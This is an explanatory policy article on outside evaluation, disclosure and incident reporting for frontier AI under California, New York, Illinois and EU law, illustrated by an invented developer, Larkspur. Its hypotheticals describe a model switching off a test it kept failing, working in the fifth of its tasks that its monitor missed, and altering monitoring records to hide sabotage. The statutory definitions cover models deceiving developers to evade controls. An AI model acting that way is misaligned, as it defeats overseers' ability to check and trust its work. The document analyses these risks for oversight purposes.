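# Third-Party Evaluation, Disclosure and Incident Reporting for Frontier AI

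## What outside assessment, disclosure and incident reporting are

Outside assessment, disclosure and incident reporting are the three main legal tools governments use to try to learn how dangerous the most capable AI systems are. A disclosure rule requires the company that builds a system to publish information about it or file that information with an authority. An incident-reporting rule requires the company to tell an authority when certain things go wrong. In an outside assessment, a third party (someone other than the company) examines the company's models or conduct.

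The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, makes the same division. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only Illinois also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor.

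### Frontier developers and what they alone know

The three state laws follow one template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the California definitions serve for all three. The text of the California law is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer*, which has the heavier duties, is a frontier developer that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outside the statutes, people use "frontier model" loosely for the most capable models of the day.

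These laws cover *catastrophic risk*, a term they define more narrowly than people do in conversation. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover, for example, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice to a million people.

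A frontier developer holds nearly everything an outsider would need to judge such a risk. It has the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It also has its own test results, including those for versions it never released, the logs of what the model did, and the emails in which someone decided that a worrying result was acceptable. Members of the public can type questions into a released model and see its answers, but nobody outside the company can do even that with a model that so far only its own staff use. Developers also do much of the safety testing themselves, which makes each one the main assessor of its own product, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

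California's legislature cited this dependence as a reason for acting. In the opening findings of SB 53, it acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### What companies must publish and report

Developers disclose information in a few standard documents. A *frontier AI framework* sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, for instance which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold back a model. A *transparency report* comes out with each new model and covers its intended uses and, for a large developer, a summary of the risk assessments. Companies often publish it inside a longer *system card* or *model card*. Some developers also write a *risk report*, an argument with evidence about how much risk their models pose. The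 company writes all of these documents and chooses most of what goes in them.

Incident reporting starts from an event. SB 53 gives the name *critical safety incident* to four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
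- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harming anyone. European law has its own term, "serious incident". An incident report can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, though often only after the damage is done.

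Outside assessment is much harder to define. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), describes it as a family of closely related practices in which outside parties "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" models or systems, though those four verbs describe rather different tasks.

### Four activities under one name

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use the terms auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, which leads them to expect the wrong things. It gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Some red teams look for unforeseen harms, and it helps if their members are varied and free to choose what to try. Others check whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists following a fixed protocol. A company that commissions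 one kind when it needs the other will benefit little.

For frontier AI, four activities need separate names. *Model evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can carry out a cyberattack. A *compliance audit* checks whether the company did what a law, or its own published rules, required. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. In the *review of a risk report*, an outsider reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. An *investigation after an incident* is an attempt to reconstruct what happened and why.

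Any of these can come out well while another comes out badly. An invented developer, Larkspur, has a framework that commits it to run a fixed set of hacking exercises before each release and to add safeguards if the model solves more than half of them. Its new model solves 38 percent, and Larkspur releases it. Some months later, an auditor confirms from the records that staff ran every exercise and applied the rule as written, so the compliance audit is clean. Meanwhile, an outside evaluator gives the same model better software tools and ten attempts at each exercise, where Larkspur had allowed one. The model now solves 70 percent and gets through the defenses of a simulated company network without help. Larkspur followed its framework and still released a dangerous model, because the framework's rule was poor.

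The opposite can also happen. Suppose the evaluator had tried everything and found that the model could barely hack, but the auditor discovered that Larkspur's engineers had used it for three months before anyone ran the exercises. The model would be harmless as far as hacking goes, but the company would still have broken its own rule, which matters mostly for the next model.

Suppose the evaluation and the audit both go well, and a reviewer then examines Larkspur's risk report. Larkspur argues that its model could not sabotage the company's own software because a monitoring program checks the model's work and would raise the alarm. The reviewer asks how often the program catches sabotage planted by testers, but nobody has measured this. Larkspur's conclusion may well be true, but Larkspur has not shown it. Even a favorable review could be mistaken, because reviewers often rely on the company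 for facts. If Larkspur writes that the program covers all of the model's work when it covers only four fifths, the reviewer can accept a wrong conclusion even though the reasoning is sound.

An investigation might find that the model, while working on Larkspur's code one night, switched off a test it kept failing, and that a faulty update then went out to customers. Investigators might also find from the logs that the job ran in the fifth that the program never covered. The evaluator, the auditor and the reviewer had all been satisfied, and each may have done the job properly. Alternatively, the investigators might trace the fault to an engineer's slip and clear the model of blame. That would be little evidence of what the model would do next time, and an evaluator could still find it dangerous the following week.

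Results depend heavily on method even within a single activity, as the gap between Larkspur's 38 percent and the evaluator's 70 percent suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that results are hard to compare because assessors have no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities and so design their studies differently. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

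### How real assessments vary

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research sorts actual and proposed assessments by how they work. He first distinguishes *fact generation*, in which the assessor produces a new fact, from *evidence analysis*, in which the assessor weighs the available facts and draws a conclusion about risk. He classes the dangerous-capability tests run by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute as fact generation, along with penetration testing, in which outsiders attack a company's computer security to find holes. He classes METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models as evidence analysis, along with a proposal for compliance reviews. His table doesn't include investigations after an incident, which would presumably need both.

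Buck thinks it "pretty weird" that well-known papers on AI auditing treat the two as one. They require different skills, and he suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts needed to judge risk, and the company should report the rest. If he is right, much outside assessment will depend on disclosure, and the three legal means are less separate than they appear in the statutes.

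Assessments also differ in how much the reader can see. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for cases where a conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out, though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to change the term. The assessor has seen private material and tells readers only that things look all right. The secrets may be the company's or the assessor's own, such as test questions that would be useless once public. Laundering lets a developer share more with the assessor, but readers have to take more on trust.

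Assessors also have to decide how to rate a company on information it withholds. Giving a bad mark for anything withheld encourages disclosure, but the mark is then no longer the assessor's best guess at the truth. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind thought the scorecard less credible as a result. Giving a best guess instead avoids that complaint, but it lets a company get a better mark by hiding bad information.

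Timing poses a similar dilemma. An assessor can ask whether a developer is handling today's risks, which Buck thinks will probably look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. Or the assessor can ask whether the developer is on track to handle later risks, but the answer then depends on contentious assumptions about the future. Assessors also choose whether to compare companies. A ranking puts pressure on the laggards but makes every company warier of sharing secrets with whoever compiles it, and METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for such comparisons. These distinctions are one practitioner's, and Redwood does reviews of this kind itself, but they explain why two reports labelled "third-party assessment" may have almost nothing in common.

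### Who assesses, and who reads the result

Several kinds of assessor could do any of these jobs. A private firm charges a fee, which the developer usually pays. If a government designates such a firm as qualified to judge AI risk, it is called an *independent verification organization*. A non-profit may be funded by donations but still need the developer's goodwill to get access, though Buck says that losing official relations with developers would not be an existential threat to Redwood. Academics are freer to publish and mostly work with publicly available systems. A government institute has public money and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons. It doesn't always need the developer's permission. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

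According to Bogen, an assessment's independence depends on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings become public, so the type of organization alone does not determine it. By this measure, a government institute that tests only what a company offers and keeps the results to itself is less independent than an academic with an ordinary user account. However, the academic has only *black-box* access, which is limited to inputs and outputs, while an assessor with *white-box* access can inspect the weights and inner workings. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with continuing access.

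A finding can go to the public, a regulator or the company's board, and each can respond differently. Customers and journalists can object publicly. A regulator may be able to investigate or fine the company. A board can stop a release immediately, but it is responsible for the company's interests as well as public safety. In California, the transparency report goes on the developer's website, while incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law. In Illinois, the auditor's report goes to the developer, which must publish a redacted copy. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, the outside auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Business Standard. If Larkspur's evaluator reported only to such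 a committee, Larkspur's customers might never hear about the 70 percent.

### The main instruments

Most of the binding law on frontier models in the United States comes from the states. In a November 2026 survey, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes federal policy as largely voluntary and notes that several bipartisan bills that would require audits and incident reports have yet to become law. The White House Accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Besides SB 53, California has two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, whose sponsors announced in June that they were amending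 them to work together on standards for independent assessors (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and disclose risks and to report incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes this similarity to the American state laws. Developers may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the Code provides for outside evaluators.

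| Instrument | Place | Status | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, incident reporting |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure, incident reporting |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted July 2026; takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | California | Sponsors announced joint amendments in June 2026 | Outside assessment |
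| AI Act with Code of Practice | European Union | Act in force; Code voluntary | Disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States (federal) | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Outside assessment |

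## The case for disclosure first

The three American state laws rely mainly on disclosure because an earlier, stricter bill failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the group's principles under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 followed within months. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations and called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

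Two other documents make the same case. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out the company's own proposal while SB 53 was still before the legislature. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defended the approach and advised California on how to carry it out. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the Carnegie report and the California report.

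None of these authors thinks disclosure is enough. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a package of publication, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, though they decline to argue for any particular bill. The position is mostly about order, with disclosure requirements now and stricter rules once there is evidence to base them on.

### The argument

Put together from the three documents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

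1. Developers know more than any government about their models and about how to manage the risks.
2. The science of testing is so immature that a test written into law would soon be the wrong test.
3. Governments will probably need stricter rules later, and they need evidence to write them well.
4. Disclosure produces that evidence.
5. The state can enforce a published promise, so the public gets some protection in the meantime.
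6. Disclosure costs little.
7. Therefore governments should start with disclosure.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting the companies, which hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. This trust assumes that developers have the best judgment about what to do, as well as the facts about their models. But a company with that judgment can still have commercial reasons not to use it. Ziosi and colleagues accept this, which is why they want government bodies to check the companies' claims.

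The claim about testing has good support. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". They note that scores on exams written for humans may be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. They also cite new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could make tests understate the danger. Anthropic argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

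Suppose California had written Larkspur's rule on hacking exercises into law in 2025. Larkspur's model, at 38 percent, would have been legal, and so would any similar model from a competitor, until the legislature amended the statute. Larkspur can correct its own framework in an afternoon, though it can loosen it just as quickly. But this objection applies only to tests fixed in statute. A regulator or outside assessor who could choose the tests and change them every few months would avoid much of the problem, so the immaturity of testing doesn't by itself show that disclosure should come first.

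The point about evidence starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review that Bommasani and colleagues rely on. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prepare. Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma, because a government can require it early without guessing which safeguards work.

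The California report is a decent example of how this could work. It came out as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June, and the final version says that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown in between. Much of the evidence it cites comes from the companies' own documents. In February Anthropic had reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. In April OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. A panel advising a state government could use this evidence because the companies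 had published it.

They had published it voluntarily, though, so the example shows that disclosure is useful but not that a law is necessary. Anthropic responds that a company can withdraw a voluntary disclosure, and that a legal duty would stop companies from doing so as their models become more powerful.

Someone also has to turn the evidence into rules. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The task is wider in New York, where from 2028 the state office that administers the law must recommend any changes to it that the office thinks necessary.

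The evidence also has to be available before a disaster happens. Ziosi and colleagues report that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented concerns, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without authorization. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", but they treat these developments as a reason to implement SB 53 well and then build on it, rather than to stop collecting evidence and start writing stricter rules.

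For enforcement, Anthropic proposed that each company certify that it follows its published framework and that the law forbid lying about compliance. A lie would be a clear violation, existing whistleblower protections would cover anyone who exposed it, and the authorities could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. California's SB 53 goes further by making it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its own framework, even if it openly admits the failure.

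Disclosure costs little mainly because the biggest companies already do most of the work. Anthropic says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have frameworks similar to its own. It wanted to exempt smaller developers and suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. SB 53 sets the revenue threshold for its heavier duties at $500 million, and Anthropic endorsed the law, citing its flexibility and its exemption of smaller companies. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, which should let a developer write one framework for all of them. But a duty that companies already meet changes little, so the gain would come from requiring careless companies to start publishing and preventing careful ones from stopping.

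Some of the people making this case have an interest in it. Anthropic was proposing rules for itself. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie report lists both moves. These interests are a reason to look closely at what the resulting statutes require, though they don't make the argument wrong.

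### What the framework and the transparency report must contain

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
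- applying safeguards in response to the results;
- reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
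- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers.

The company decides what to write under each heading. It has to describe its thresholds, but the Act doesn't set them. It also has to describe its approach to using third parties, and on a plain reading it could write that it doesn't use any. It must review the framework once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If Larkspur raised its pass mark from 50 percent to 75, it would have to announce this and give a reason, but the Act gives the state no power to refuse the change.

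A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Larkspur could comply by reporting 38 percent and no outside evaluators, which would at least show readers that nobody else had checked the number.

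Under this law, releasing a model means making it available to someone outside the company, but giving it to an evaluator doesn't count. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in-house for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it. The law covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the public records law.

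A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full text for five years. The statute doesn't specify who may ask to see the full text, although the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill gives the annual auditor the unredacted versions.

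### Whistleblowers and penalties

A reader of a framework usually can't tell whether the company follows it, but some of the company's employees can. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. These protections don't cover reports to journalists. An engineer who works on something else and finds a problem isn't a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower law still applies.

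If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give whoever used it a monthly update on the investigation, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. A director whom the employee has accused doesn't get that briefing.

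A large frontier developer faces penalties for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The ban on false or misleading statements doesn't cover statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Smaller frontier developers must also publish required documents and must not mislead, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

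### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten one in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewritten version closely tracks California's law. The text from the New York State Senate repeats the ten headings, the transparency report, the redaction rule and the summaries of internal-use risk almost word for word. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. The New York wording may make it harder for developers to write in generalities.

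Earlier drafts of the New York law had whistleblower protections and third-party audits, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois law has whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed Illinois bill also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would help anyone comparing many models. The penalty figures for Illinois come from a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

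| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
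| Developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | No | Yes | Yes |

The disclosure statement in the last row is closer to a business registration than a safety document. In New York it lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the office that administers the law.

### Publishing and filing

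A company that publishes a document lets anyone check it, including rivals, academics and former staff. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to improve accountability, competition and public trust. However, the company has to leave out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor, and it will want to leave out more. If it files the document with a regulator instead, it can include the sensitive parts, but scrutiny then depends on whether the regulator has time to read the document and staff who can understand it.

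The European Union relies more on filing with regulators. Under its Code of Practice, developers send fuller versions of their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the public sees a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws the same contrast between California's public transparency reports and the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. California does require filing for risks from internal use, but asks only for summaries. New York could move toward the European model without a new law, because its office may consider requiring companies to file their frameworks.

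The argument for disclosure depends on whether companies publish their documents or file them with a regulator. If the aim is to gather evidence for later rules, filing might work as well as publication or better, since the regulator sees more. If the aim is for customers and researchers to put pressure on careless companies, they need to see the documents themselves. How much they can learn from the documents published so far is a separate, empirical question.

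### The company writes both the promise and the report

An obvious objection is that the developer decides what to promise, tests its own model and reports on whether it kept the promise. Larkspur, which released a dangerous model without breaking its own framework, could have complied with SB 53 throughout. The duty to follow one's own framework may even reward vague promises. An investigator can check whether Larkspur applied its pass mark, because it is a number, but would find it very hard to show that a rival had broken a promise to "give due weight to all relevant results".

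The California report by Bommasani and colleagues contains some of the best material for the objection. It discusses the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and the oil industry, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. Both industries misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. They had plenty of expertise, so expertise alone is a weak reason to trust a company's account. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, and add that only time will show whether real accountability matches the companies' public declarations.

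Supporters of disclosure have several replies. A company that lies in its disclosures breaks the law, and its safety staff can report it. Publication also lets outsiders tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, as Anthropic argues, so a weak framework should embarrass the company that wrote it. Ziosi and colleagues also describe the approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

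These replies address the account better than the promise. A whistleblower can warn the Attorney General of a grave danger even if the company has fully followed its framework, but creating a danger is not among the four kinds of conduct that SB 53 penalizes. Embarrassment works only if someone reads the framework and the company cares. The statute also provides for little verification. It gives no agency the power to test a model, requires no outside audit, and omits the legal safe harbor for third-party evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. Anthropic itself has moved on to proposing mandatory testing in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

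The state could address this more directly by setting minimum standards for what companies promise. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a May bill from Senator Gounardes, would have the office administering the RAISE Act adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, strict enough to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult academics, developers and civil society, and would review the standards every year and update them as the science changed. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a pass mark like Larkspur's might no longer be acceptable. The office would have to know what a good pass mark is, and the case for disclosure first rests on the premise that nobody in government knows that yet. By the 2028 deadline, it would have about a year and a half of New York disclosures to learn from.

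## The case for incident reporting

A developer's framework can only cover dangers that the developer thought of. Trouble in real use may reveal a danger that nobody had tested for. Supporters of incident reporting want the government to hear about such incidents quickly and other developers to learn from them.

Larkspur's evaluator ran hacking exercises, for example, but nobody checked whether the model would switch off a software test that it kept failing. This behavior was discovered only after a faulty update had reached customers. A competitor's model might well do the same, and the competitor couldn't learn about the problem from Larkspur's system card.

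The aviation industry has long shared lessons from its incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams investigate incidents at length and how bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keep the results in public databases, so that every airline can avoid repeating another's mistake. Commercial flying has become much safer over several decades, and the paper credits much of the improvement to these shared records.

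Incident reporting also adds little work when nothing goes wrong. A developer must produce a transparency report with every new model, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit every year, but a developer has to file an incident report only after an incident. With incident reporting, legislators do not have to guess which tests will matter in two years.

The California Legislature gave a more urgent reason in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), arguing that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". On this view, a report is mainly a warning, so it has to arrive quickly even if it is incomplete. A report meant to teach other companies can take months, but it has to explain the cause and reach those companies.

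### Which events count

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so all three cover the same four kinds of event. Three of the four require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

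Under California's SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The law's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that also covers thefts that damage property, but that definition doesn't apply to the duty to report.

European law covers much more. The AI Act's definition, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* gives it, is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

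- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In Europe, a single death is enough for a serious incident, even if the model contributed to it only indirectly. A user's death caused by a chatbot's bad advice could therefore qualify. In the American states, the same death would probably not be a critical safety incident, since nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it.

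The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's voluntary Code that deals with the most dangerous models, also sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", including the theft of model weights. A breach isn't on the AI Act's list of results that make an incident serious, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident, although losing the weights might itself count as serious harm to property.

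### Who must report, and how soon

In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, including those with too little revenue to be required to have a framework, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, but the authorities have to review only developers' reports.

The European duty applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act requires these providers to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Code sets deadlines in days. In November 2025 the European Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

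| Law | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A "determination" that it occurred, or facts that support a "reasonable belief" | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
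| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that it poses this risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
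| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |

The Illinois reporting periods come from the engrossed bill, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the same periods for the signed Act. The California and New York statutes also contain the 24-hour reporting duty that summaries of the Illinois law often mention.

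The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose that on March 1 Larkspur's staff find altered records in their monitoring program, with good evidence that the model altered them to hide sabotage. After checking, they conclude on March 20 that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report would have been due on March 4. In California, if "discovering" an incident means reaching a firm conclusion, it wouldn't be due until April 4. New York's deadline could be March 4 or March 23, because the statute lists both a determination and a reasonable belief as starting points without specifying that the earlier one governs. Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version where the two older laws differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and here they dropped "determination" as a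 starting point.

In Europe a company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. The American laws only require a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, so a developer that monitors its models badly may have less to report.

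### What the report contains, and who reads it

An American report can be very short. The form covers the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

A European report starts with the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report with a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that such evidence is "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily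 lost", so companies have to keep track of it before an incident happens.

California's Office of Emergency Services can send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The legislature exempted these reports from the public records law because, it said, publication "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

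Each state must also give its governor and legislators an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Anonymity makes the reports less useful, because so few companies train models of this size that a description detailed enough to help an engineer might identify the company. None of the three laws requires an authority to warn other developers about an incident, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to share lessons. The European Code makes no provision for publishing incident reports either.

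### Near misses

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines a *near miss* as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Aviation databases record near misses as well as accidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that they reserve "accident" for events with serious damage or casualties, and use "incident" for the precursors and near misses that expose a weakness before an accident happens.

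*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for a definition of an AI incident that includes near misses and gives companies a clear procedure for deciding what counts. The paper finds both features in other security-critical sectors. Under the NTSB's rules, for instance, an aircraft operator must report the failure of an internal turbine part if debris escapes from the engine other than through the exhaust, even if nobody is hurt. A mechanic can tell whether the rule applies by looking at the engine.

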